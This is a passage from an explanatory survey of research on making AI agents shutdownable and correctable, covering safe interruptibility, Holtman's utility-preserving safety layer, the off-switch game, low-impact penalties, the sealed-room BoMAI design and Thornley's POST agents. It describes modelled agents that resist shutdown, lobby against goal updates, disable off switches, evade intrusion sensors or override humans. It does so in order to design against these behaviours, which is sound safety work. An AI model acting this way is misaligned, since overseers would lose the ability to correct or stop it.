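"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives an example with two places. In the first, the agent gets a reward of 0.9 per step and is never interrupted. In the second, it gets 1 per step, but an interruption forces a move with no reward. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. Without interruptions, going to the second place is worth 2 and staying in the first is worth 1.8. If the probability of interruption is at least a half, going to the second is worth at most 1.75. An agent that takes interruptions into account therefore stays in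 the first place, while a safely interruptible agent still learns to go to the second.

Whether an agent is safely interruptible can depend on a detail of its learning algorithm. Q-learning estimates the value of an action as if the agent will take the best available action next, so actions forced by an interruption don't affect the estimate. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action the agent takes next, even if it was forced. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its updates use an action drawn from the agent's own policy in place of the forced one.

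Orseau and Armstrong also prove that an ideal agent, which learns to act optimally in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, can be made safely interruptible. No computer could run this agent. They present the result as a "counter-example" to the concern that a superintelligent agent may resist being shut down. It counts against the claim that every sufficiently capable learner will resist, since few agents in the literature are more capable.

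The guarantee only concerns the long run, and the agent must be able to ignore some interruptions to keep exploring. In the theorem about the ideal agent, the chance of ignoring an interruption at step t is 1/log(t + 1). If the logarithm is natural, that is still about 7% after a million steps. The theorems about Q-learning and the modified Sarsa also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes a permanent shutdown. All the results assume that the designers chose the right reward function.

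Orseau and Armstrong don't know whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. They also suggest that scheduled interruptions may require a completely different solution, because an agent that people switch off every night at 2am should prepare for it. News coverage described the work as Google's "big red button". *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a follow-up on systems of several agents, calls that description misleading. It is easy to install a kill switch but difficult to train an agent that doesn't learn to avoid it.

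### Holtman's safety layer

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) returns to compensation but calculates it differently. The 2015 formula starts from the action before the press and calculates as if no press followed. Holtman's starts from the situation at the moment of the press and compares the value of continuing with the old goals to the value of continuing with the new ones, which removes the advantage of the mechanical arm. In one simulation, an agent can build the arm for free and then gamble ten cars' worth of production on double or nothing. An agent with the 2015 formula gambles even with a 30% chance of winning, while Holtman's agent doesn't gamble if its chance is below 50%.

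Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, replaces the button with an input terminal, where authorised people can upload new goals, including the goal of switching off. The agent has a permanent "container" reward function with a replaceable "payload" reward function inside it. When the payload changes from p to i, the agent's reward for that step is

(reward according to i) + V(p) − V(i)

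V(p) is the total future reward, discounted for delay, that an agent with payload p could expect from this point if p stayed in force permanently, and V(i) is the same quantity for payload i. If the expected total is 100 under the old payload and 40 under the new one, the agent gets a balancing reward of 60, so its total is 100 whether or not the payload changes.

Holtman tests this in a simulated car factory. The first payload gives 2 points per petrol car and 1 per electric car. After six steps, people decide they no longer want petrol cars and upload a payload that gives −2 per petrol car and 1 per electric car. In each step, the agent can build ten cars of either kind, or nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby for a delay to the update. Without the balancing term, the agent lobbies whenever lobbying works at all, and if lobbying is effective enough, the people never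 make the update. With the term, it builds petrol cars for six steps and electric cars after that, however effective lobbying would be.

Holtman proves two properties. Under S1, the agent always takes the same action as an agent that will keep the current payload forever. Under S2, the agent's choice doesn't depend on who or what controls future uploads.

The proof of S1 is by induction on the number of steps left. The inductive claim is that any state is worth V(p) to the agent, where p is the payload from the previous step. With no steps left, the state's value and V(p) are both zero. The inductive step assumes the claim holds with n steps left and adds one more.

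1. The current payload is i. At the next step, i will be the payload from the step before, so by the claim, the next state is worth V(i) as calculated there.
2. The agent therefore picks the action with the best sum of immediate and future reward according to i. An agent with i as its permanent payload would do the same. The balancing payment can't affect the choice, because it is the same for every action.
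3. The best action is worth V(i) before the payment. Adding V(p) − V(i) gives V(p), which proves the claim for n + 1 steps.

S2 follows because an agent that plans as though i will last forever has no use for predictions about the terminal, as long as the signals inside its computer don't affect the rest of the world in some other way.

### Bureaucratic blindness and its side effects

The agent may know exactly when an update will come, but S1 makes it plan as though the update will never come. In one simulation, the agent stops production at step six to build extra equipment for petrol cars. The update arrives immediately afterwards, and the agent never uses the equipment. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares it to a government agency that keeps approving solar panel subsidies under the old rules until the day the policy changes. The blindness is partly desirable, because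 a project team that plans as if nobody will cancel its project doesn't spend its budget lobbying management against cancelling it.

But the blindness also creates a safety problem. In another simulation, the equipment for electric cars will break at step ten unless the agent gives up one petrol car at step three to prevent it. The agent doesn't, and the factory stands idle soon after the update. As with the broken button, the agent won't give up anything for the sake of something that only matters after its goals change. Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 whenever the agent's ability to earn points from electric cars falls below a threshold, and the agent then prevents the breakdown. But if people later wanted the factory to make paperclips, this penalty wouldn't have protected the equipment for that. Holtman therefore suggests adding penalties for a large and varied set of possible goals.

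The penalty also partly helps with successors. The agent would otherwise be indifferent between a stoppable and an unstoppable controller for a second petrol car line, but the penalty makes it choose the stoppable one. The penalty has no effect on a controller that makes only petrol engines, because an engine doesn't count as a car. Holtman expects advanced agents to keep control of their helpers anyway, since they may need to give them different tasks later, which is plausible but hasn't been proved.

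*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* states that its agent meets all five requirements that Soares and colleagues set for the shutdown problem, and a sixth about maintenance. The formal proofs cover two of the original five: the agent pursues its normal goals before the shutdown button is pressed, and it switches to its new goals afterwards. The case for the rest depends on simulations, physical design and informal arguments about incentives.

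Holtman's second paper shows that an agent can meet all six and still lobby. In an extended version of the factory, if people upload a new payload and the agent keeps building petrol cars, they conclude that something is broken and sabotage the petrol equipment. This never happens, because Holtman's agent would obey the update. But before the update, the agent plans as though it will keep building petrol cars forever, so its plans take the sabotage into account. Delaying the update would delay the sabotage, so at intermediate levels of lobbying power the agent lobbies for a delay. At high levels it doesn't. Holtman finds this encouraging but doubts that anyone can remove the incentive in every real case.

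While trying to prove the earlier design safe, Holtman also found a stranger problem. Holtman couldn't complete the proof without assuming that the outside world behaves the same whichever reward function the agent has. Without that assumption, the agent has an incentive to build a device that wrecks electric car production if the device detects an agent with only the reward function that applies after the button press. Such an agent exists only in the calculation of the compensation, where wrecking its production lowers the amount subtracted. The real agent therefore gets more compensation when the button is pressed, so it lobbies for an earlier press. Holtman then changed the formula so that building the device no longer benefits the agent.

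### A version that learns

Holtman's first theorems are about agents that know exactly how their world works. The second paper adds an agent that learns to predict the world from its own records and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. Holtman presents this construction as "an existence proof that the safety layer" is compatible with machine learning.

The prediction system treats the terminal's signals separately from the rest of the world, and the conditions for the proofs hold inside the learned model by design. S2 therefore holds from the moment someone switches the agent on, even if its predictions are terrible. A version of S1 holds too, since the agent acts as the same learner would if its payload were permanent. This is an advantage over Orseau and Armstrong's result, which guarantees good behaviour only in the long run, and over a rule against breaking vases, which an agent can't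 reliably follow until it has learned what breaks them.

Almost any learning method can supply the predictions, as long as it finishes in finite time and uses finite memory. But the agent has to choose its actions by searching through possible plans, and its payload has to be code that scores predicted outcomes. Holtman notes that a typical Q-learning agent, initialised with random values, is unlikely to satisfy S2 exactly from the start. The proof thus shows that one way of using machine learning is compatible with the safety layer, but not that training a system by some other method will produce such a layer. An agent that satisfies S2 could also still accidentally blow up the factory because of a bad prediction.

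### Conditions on the button and the computer

The agent needs a clear signal that someone has pressed the button or uploaded new goals. Holtman's model assumes that an undamaged terminal always passes on the latest upload. Such a terminal is much easier to build than a sensor that detects when the agent is manipulating people, which Holtman considers infeasible.

Tampering with the button must also leave the agent worse off. Compensation ensures that the agent neither gains nor loses from the press itself, but the agent may have other reasons to touch the button, such as a need for spare parts. In Holtman's simulations, the agent leaves the button alone if disabling it reduces car production in that step by 1%. If disabling it has no effect on production, the agent is indifferent, and if it raises production by 1%, the agent either disables the button or presses it. One way to make tampering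 harder is to have a remote centre regularly send the agent signed permission to continue, so that people can "press the button" by stopping these messages. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key.

The theorems in the second paper also assume that nothing can damage or alter the agent's computer, because the model places it outside the world. The first paper puts the reward function inside the world, which gives the agent a reason to protect it but also lets outsiders bargain with the agent to change it. In one simulation, the agent agrees to remove its own compensation term in exchange for six petrol cars. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function, it requires 5,006 cars. But a very large penalty could make the agent devote a lot of resources to protection against meteorites, and a blackmailer could extract cars from it with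 a threat that isn't very credible.

For a physical version, Holtman proposes putting the computer in a separate building with five metres of mostly empty space around it, and penalising the agent whenever its sensors detect an intrusion. The penalty only deters an agent that predicts it correctly. Holtman imagines an agent that paints pink polka dots on a robot and wrongly predicts that the sensors will almost certainly miss it. The agent sends the robot in to feed the computer false production figures, but the robot corrupts the software, and S2 no longer holds after that. Holtman thinks this particular mistake is unlikely, because a commercially useful system should be able to predict whether a radar will notice a robot.

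## When does an assistant that is unsure of our wishes let us switch it off?

An indifferent agent has no reason to resist a press of its off switch or to keep the switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted a machine with a positive reason to preserve its switch. Their robot is trying to do what the person wants, and it treats a press as useful evidence about what that is.

The off-switch game is a simple assistance game. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share one utility function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a probability for each thing the person might want (its prior) and revises these probabilities as it watches the person act. Researchers first called the framework cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), after inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete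 Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also models the wider shutdown problem as an assistance game, by attaching a shutdown instruction to every act.

### Why does waiting pay?

Let U be the utility of the robot's proposed action to the person, and let switching the robot off have a utility of 0. The robot has only a probability for each possible value of U, so acting at once has an expected utility of E[U]. If it waits for the person's decision, a rational person allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. The outcome is then worth the larger of U and 0, so waiting has an expected utility of E[max(U, 0)].

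The incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative. max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. Waiting is therefore at least as good as either alternative. If the robot thinks the action might help but might also do harm, waiting is strictly better than both.

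Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. If the robot waits, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The incentive to wait is therefore 8 − 4 = 4. If the switch were broken, the robot would give up to 4 to repair it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the proof mirrors the standard value-of-information theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who can act on it. Here the information is whether U is positive or negative, which the person reveals by pressing the switch or leaving it alone. If the person pressed the switch at random, waiting would be a gamble between acting and switching off, which can't be worth more than the better of the two. Because a press carries information about U, the robot may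 prefer acting before a press and switching off after one. Thorstad describes a dog with similar preferences, which would rather eat what it has found on a walk but drops it when asked.

The robot's uncertainty can be about facts rather than the person's values. A robot that knows exactly what the person cares about may still not know that the bridge ahead is closed. As long as the person might know a fact like this that the robot doesn't, pressing the off switch gives the robot information.

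### What if the person makes mistakes?

Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. If the robot waits, it gets the +10 with probability 0.8(1 − e) and the −20 with probability 0.2e. Waiting is then worth

8(1 − e) − 4e = 8 − 12e

Acting at once is still worth 4, so the robot waits only if e is below one third.

Now suppose the robot has learned more about the person and is 99% sure that the action is good. Acting is worth 9.9 − 0.2 = 9.7, and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e. The robot waits only if e is below about 2%. A person who errs 10% of the time could have stopped the robot when it was 80% sure, but can't now because the robot acts without waiting.

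Whether the robot waits depends on the size of the possible gains and harms as well as on its confidence. Let G be the expected gain from the action's good outcomes and H the expected harm from its bad ones. Whenever acting looks better than switching off, the robot waits if e is below H/(G + H). If the bad outcome in the example were −500 instead of −20, a robot that was 99% sure of a good outcome would have an H of 5 and would wait at error rates of up to about 34%. So a very confident robot can remain correctable if it accounts for a small chance of disaster.

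Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more optimistic model of human error, in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. The person allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is here the mathematical constant, U is the action's value to the person, and β measures how error-prone the person is. With β = 5, the person stops the +10 action about 12% of the time but allows the −20 action less than 2% of the time, so waiting is worth about 7.

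For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the incentive to wait is σ²s − |μ|c. Here s is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing the action rises with U, and c is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's decisions track U closely. The second is what the robot would expect to lose by waiting if the person's decisions were random. They think it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to show the child an off switch, because the right action is fairly certain and the passenger is unreliable.

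### Fully updated deference

An assistant that is good at its job keeps learning what the person wants, so it has less and less reason to wait for the person's decision. Once it is certain what the person wants, letting someone who might err decide can only make the result worse. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* uses this to object to the whole approach, and adds that a far-sighted machine would start resisting shutdown before it was certain.

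Suppose an AI believes that people have one of two goals, each equally likely. If it pursues a compromise, it will score 50 points whichever goal they have. If it lets people switch it off, they will score 70 on their own, because they know their goal. Allowing the shutdown is better than compromising, but the AI could also prevent the shutdown, study people until it knows their goal, and then score 100. If studying them lowers that score by less than 30 points, the AI will resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

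The off-switch theorem seems to rule this out. A rational person who stood to gain from the AI's plan wouldn't press the switch, so the AI should take a press as a sign that the plan is worse than it thought. The objection works only if the person's judgement is faulty or the AI is wrong about what people could want.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI with a mistaken prior about what people want. The AI is certain that they want a universe full of paperclips and is unsure only about the colour, so the colour is all it can learn from them. When people rush to switch it off, it asks for their favourite colour, kills them all and makes red paperclips.

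The same post reports an exchange about this example between Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Russell replied that an AI would behave like this only if its designers gave zero probability to every wish except paperclips. He added that if the prior excluded the exact truth but included something 0.1% away from it, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had. Yudkowsky answered that any learning rule anyone knows how to write down would settle on goals far from human values, even after the AI had collected all the evidence worth collecting. People still couldn't correct an AI built with a perfect rule, though it wouldn't need correction.

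According to Astral Codex Ten, the main question is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct. That seems right, but neither Russell nor Yudkowsky offered evidence about how wrong a realistic prior would be. The objection still shows that uncertainty about goals can't replace a good prior.

Another reply accepts the loss of deference because, if the machine's beliefs are accurate, overriding a mistaken shutdown gives the person more of what they want. In the example with 99% confidence, if the person errs 5% of the time, acting is worth 9.7 to the person and waiting about 9.4. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove a general version in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, for a game in which a person repeatedly gives orders and a robot decides whether to follow them. The best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly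 rational. Otherwise it sometimes disobeys, which leaves the person better off on average. They suggest that a self-driving car should hand over control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches on manual mode by accident.

But people mostly need an off switch for when the machine's beliefs are inaccurate. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, but such actions are good only half the time. The person's error rate is still 5%. The robot acts at once, and the person loses 5 on average, whereas waiting would have gained them 4.25 on average. The robot cannot tell this case from the one in which overriding the person was right.

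### What the theorem assumes about the machine

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when programmers make an error in the machine's utility function or prior. In its example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which it is and gives an order. One machine in ten has a sign error that makes it calculate the −50 as +54. A faulty machine therefore values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so no order can give it a reason to choose the safe action. In 5% of cases, the machine is faulty and the risky action is worth −50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. No other case is worth more than 2, so the person should expect a net loss whatever orders they give.

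Letting the person order a shutdown after the machine has started the risky action doesn't help, because a faulty machine ignores that order too. This is consistent with the off-switch theorem, where the robot has an incentive to wait because it believes the action might do harm. The faulty machine has no such belief.

Carey then considers machines that programmers have hard-coded to obey shutdown orders. The person can order the safe action and then order a shutdown, which yields 1 from a working machine and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if a faulty machine can take a route on which nobody can give the shutdown order, it will. A large reward for shutting down removes that incentive, but it also makes the working machines shut down, so they achieve nothing. A simple form of utility indifference works if the route would leave the machine slightly worse off, but fails if it would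 leave the machine slightly better off.

Milli and colleagues suggest two precautions for designers who don't trust their own model of the person. The first is to err on the side of including too many features in the model. In their simulations, robots whose models left out features the person cared about disobeyed too often, and sometimes served the person worse than blind obedience would have. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features erred towards obedience and still did better than a blindly obedient robot. The second precaution is a trial period in which the robot follows every order and checks whether its model can explain the orders. If it can't, the robot keeps obeying. A trial of ten orders improved the results of robots with missing features and didn't worsen the results of the others.

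A trial period can't catch every error. Carey imagines a robot that classes a good action and a bad one as the same action. It watches the person choose the good one again and again, concludes that it predicts the person perfectly, and then performs the bad one forever. If the good action was to shut down, the robot will ignore shutdown orders permanently. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is full of mistakes. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module. Carey thinks this is feasible within an assistance game but doesn't construct an example.

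*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions whether machines will value information. The theorem about free information, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Designers may not want such an agent, because many people pay special attention to the worst case, or decline to put exact probabilities on things they know little about, and may want their assistants to do the same. Agents of either kind sometimes prefer not to learn something, because they give extra weight to the danger of misleading evidence or dislike ambiguity.

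Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so real machines can at best approximate it. Neth shows that an agent that assigns any nonzero probability to updating incorrectly will turn down free information in some situation. A designer could insist on expected utility maximisation and make the approximation very good, which would make such situations rarer but not eliminate them. The machine therefore won't always defer, though it might still nearly always do so. Neth replies that a single failure could be catastrophic and that nobody has shown failures to be rare.

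The machine must also interpret the person's behaviour correctly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point, the shape the person wants needs the next block at the side, while the other shape can take it either at the side or on top. The person puts it at the side. A robot that assumes the person is building alone reasons that someone who wanted the other shape would have done this half the time. If it gave the right shape a 30% probability before the move, it gives it 46% afterwards, so it builds the wrong one. If it starts by giving the wrong shape a probability of more than two thirds, nothing the person does with the next block can correct it.

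The robot can solve this problem by assuming that the person is trying to communicate. Somebody who wanted the other shape could have made that clear by placing the block on top, so the robot can infer from a block at the side that the person doesn't want that shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a certain class of games, this reasoning lets the robot identify the goal in one step, whatever it believed at first. The class includes the block-building game but excludes many harder tasks.

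*The Oversight Game* (2025) models an AI without built-in uncertainty about our wishes. Its AI chooses between acting and asking, and the person chooses whether to oversee. The off-switch game is the special case in which the person always oversees. The AI's incentive to ask comes from the rewards it learns from, so designers need to get those rewards right but don't have to specify a prior. Experimenters have also trained assistants in other assistance games, mostly in simple simulated worlds.

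### What if the machine knows something the person doesn't?

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, remove this assumption but keep the person rational and the utility function shared. In one of their examples, an assistant writes code to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The code is either legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

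| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, running it is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0, running it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so the person agrees. The average result across the two versions is (0 + 2)/2 = 1.

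They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks about modern code. Legacy code is then worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. When the assistant asks, the person can infer that the code is modern, and so refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. Modern code is therefore worth (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5 on average. The average across both kinds of code is 1.75, and no other pair of strategies does better. So the best assistant sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational person, even though both want the same thing.

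Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the best assistant always asks if the person can see only the first digit. If the person can see the whole version number, the best assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Giving the assistant less information, or letting it send the person a short message, also reduces deference in some games.

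These existence claims show that private information can make an ideal assistant bypass the person, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often such games arise in the real world. They also prove that an assistant loses nothing by always deferring if it has no useful information that the person lacks. This remains true if the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, so a designer can restore deference by making the assistant report fully. Full reporting may be practical for a short piece of code, but a person can't read everything that a fast system with thousands of sensors observes. Aran Nayebi's construction instead ranks deference above the task.

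Garber and colleagues argue that a person might still object to an assistant that skips the question only when doing so raises the shared payoff, because the payoff function may not capture everything the person cares about. In that case, a small gain in measured payoff might not be worth losing a chance to intervene.

### What the theorem assumes about the person

Even a perfectly rational person may send a misleading signal. Neth adapts an example of Russell's in which an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects her preference. But Alice may mumble, lie or deceive herself, and if her answer misleads Rob more than about 1.2% of the time, he does better to book without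 asking.

Rob still values information in this example, and would listen to Alice if he could then decide for himself. But if 2% of answers are misleading, the booking still has an expected value of about +2.8 after a refusal, so Rob would book anyway. Deferring means giving up the choice to override her, which is why an agent can value learning and still refuse to defer. Neth calls Rob's willingness to listen "cold comfort". A designer can reduce misleading signals with a clearer channel and a check on who is pressing the switch, but the error rate at which the machine will still defer falls towards zero as its confidence rises.

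*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) considers games that last longer than one round. Suppose a robot has 100 rounds and two actions it could propose. It proposes one, and the person tells it to switch off. In a one-round game, the robot would obey. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on, do nothing for a moment, and then propose the other action. Freedman and Gleave restore obedience by giving the person a third answer, "wait", which rejects a proposal without ending the game. If a rational person still chooses to switch the robot off, the robot can infer that none of its other proposals would have been worth hearing.

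Long plans create another difficulty, because people judge them less reliably than single steps. A designer could have the robot ask about one small step at a time, but asking takes up the person's time. A household robot that asked permission to pick up every mug would be safe but useless. The theorem assumes that the person's time has no value. In the earlier example, a robot that is 99% sure of its action gains only 0.2 by asking a rational person, so it stops asking if the time each question takes is worth more than that.

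Freedman and Gleave find some reassurance in what their robots do when they fail to obey an order to switch off. The robots typically pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan that the person has just rejected. This depends on the robot understanding the rejection, so it doesn't protect against a machine with Carey's sign error.

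## What is proved about low-impact, unambitious and survival-neutral agents?

An assistance game protects people only if the machine is roughly right about what they might want. Researchers have also proposed designs that could limit the damage from an agent with a badly specified task. One penalises the agent for large changes to what it could do. The others seal the agent in a room, remove any preference about how long it runs, or rank obedience above usefulness.

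### Penalising side effects without listing them

Breaking something usually affects many goals at once. Spilt paint, for example, gets in the way of every goal that involves a clean floor. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use this observation in a method called attainable utility preservation (AUP), which discourages side effects that nobody has thought to forbid. If an agent preserves its ability to pursue a varied set of goals, it will probably also preserve its ability to pursue the goal its designers should have given it, so the designers can still correct their mistake.

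The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each one, the agent estimates how much reward it could collect from now on if it switched to that goal. It compares this figure after a proposed action with the figure after doing nothing for one step, and adds up the differences, ignoring their signs. Its reward is then

(task reward) − λ × (total change) / (total attainable after doing nothing)

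where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a factory robot has two auxiliary goals and could score 10 on each after doing nothing. A shortcut earns a task reward of 1 but breaks a machine, which lowers the attainable scores to 2 and 9. The total change is 8 + 1 = 9, so the scaled change is 9/20, or 0.45. A detour takes longer and earns only 0.9, but it lowers each attainable score only to 9.5, so the scaled change is 1/20, or 0.05. With λ = 1, the shortcut is worth 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 and the detour is worth 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, so the robot takes the detour. If λ is below 0.25, it takes the shortcut.

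The penalty also applies to gains in ability. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage the robot from hiding from people who are about to switch it off, because hiding would leave it much better able to pursue almost any goal than doing nothing would.

*Conservative Agency* proves that, under standard assumptions, a Q-learning agent's estimates of the penalised rewards converge with probability 1. The theorem doesn't cover what the agent does after that, so the evidence that AUP prevents side effects is only experimental. The experiments used five gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. Each tested one side effect: wedging a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off switch, rescuing a vase and then putting it back in danger, or blocking a moving pallet. With 30 random auxiliary goals, the full version of AUP avoided the side effect in all five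 worlds. An ordinary agent wedged the crate, bumped into the person and disabled the switch.

The version that passed every test had a perfect model of its world and simulated nine steps ahead. A version that learned from experience without a model disabled the off switch. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent is on, and each step counts 0.996 times as much as the one before. Disabling the switch now gives an attainable score of 250. Doing nothing now gives 249, because the score is calculated as if the agent will then pursue the auxiliary goal and disable the switch one step later. The agent is therefore penalised for a change of 1, although disabling the switch saved it from losing 250.

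This simpler agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at those settings it never reached its goal square. Reaching the goal ended the run, which reduced every attainable score to zero. The scaled change was then 1, so the reward for success was 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

Turner and colleagues suggest that designers could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. This works in the factory example, where the agent prefers the detour to doing nothing once λ falls below 18, well before the shortcut becomes attractive. But without the detour, the first useful thing the designers saw would be the shortcut, at a λ of about 2.2. The method therefore suits tasks with a low-impact solution. It is less suitable for tasks that require a lot of new equipment, because the agent is penalised for equipment that helps with many goals, even if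 it uses that equipment well.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adds a statistical guarantee. It describes how to adjust λ while the agent runs, using conformal methods, which are techniques for keeping a long-run error rate near a chosen level. This bounds the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, and the bound holds after a finite number of observations. Such a bound is more reassuring for mistakes that people can recover from than for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

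### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen and colleagues offer an algorithm called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, as an exception to instrumental convergence. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. It works in episodes and maximises only the reward for the current one. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn no reward.

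The agent can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received every reward it cares about. Taking over the world would therefore gain it nothing. The agent isn't averse to power and may still seek it over what happens inside the room. This exception to the thesis is consistent with the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, because the room and the short horizon make outside power useless to the agent.

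But the agent has to learn how its world works, and it might wrongly come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, rather than what the operator typed. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit the agent's experience equally well. An agent with the wrong belief could then try to trick the operator into starting some process outside that later changes the number in memory.

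Cohen and colleagues therefore give the agent a prior that penalises memory use. Each model of the world has a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells the model uses to predict events during an episode and β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, using 20 extra cells cuts a model's starting weight to about a millionth of what it would otherwise be. A model can use less memory if it leaves the outside world frozen until the door opens and computes the changes between episodes, when memory use isn't penalised. An agent that believes the outside world is frozen has no reason to influence it.

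The safety theorem assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that gives the agent a reason to influence the outside world needs more memory than a perfectly accurate model does. The proof then has three steps.

1. With probability 1, the model that the agent acts on eventually predicts the results of its behaviour almost perfectly.
2. If β is small enough, it is very likely that from some episode onwards this model uses no more memory than a perfectly accurate one.
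3. By the assumption, an accurate model with a reason to influence the outside world would use more memory than that. So the agent's model contains no such reason.

The probability of this outcome approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The theorem does not establish how small β must be or by which episode the agent will be safe. For earlier episodes, Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that the agent will learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

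The assumption about memory is plausible, since modelling a room and its surroundings should take more memory than modelling the room alone. Cohen and colleagues looked at agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, and found that agents for larger environments used more memory. This supports the general idea but doesn't test the comparison between two accurate models that the proof relies on.

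BoMAI learns from a human mentor, who chooses the actions in some episodes. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the agent's reward eventually at least matches what the mentor would get, while the chance of calling on the mentor falls to zero. They expect the agent to become vastly superhuman, because no person learns everything that their observations could teach them. But the guarantee requires the true world to be among the models the agent considers. Nobody could run such an agent, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives.

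Even in a practical version, the operator would have to reward a proposal before anyone could leave to test it, so the agent would gain from a convincing proposal even if it was wrong. Cohen and colleagues suggest that if a proposal turned out to be faulty, a better-informed team could go in and ask the agent for the best argument against its next proposal. The agent could also threaten the operator to get a higher reward, but they think such a threat would have little credibility, since the operator could defeat it by doing nothing after leaving the room.

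### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Some agents have to work outside a sealed room. Thornley proposes letting such an agent act in the world but giving it no preference about when people shut it down. The theorems about shutdown resistance, including Thornley's own, assume that the agent has complete preferences, which means roughly that, for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley's safe agent violates this assumption.

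The condition is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens up to the agent's shutdown. The agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length. For example, it would rather make ten sales in a week than five. But it has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour. The agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

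*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proves that POST and some other conditions together imply a rule for uncertain situations, called Neutrality+. If two options have the same set of possible shutdown times, the agent calculates the expected utility of each option given each shutdown time, adds these up, and picks the option with the higher total. It ignores how probable each shutdown time is.

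Suppose an agent will run for either a day or a week, with equal probability, and will earn 4 in a day or 10 in a week. It could spend 1 on lobbying against its shutdown, which would raise the probability of running for a week to 90%. An ordinary maximiser compares 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 without lobbying to 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4 with it, so it lobbies. The neutral agent decides not to lobby because it compares 4 + 10 = 14 to 3 + 9 = 12. It behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't change its chances of shutdown.

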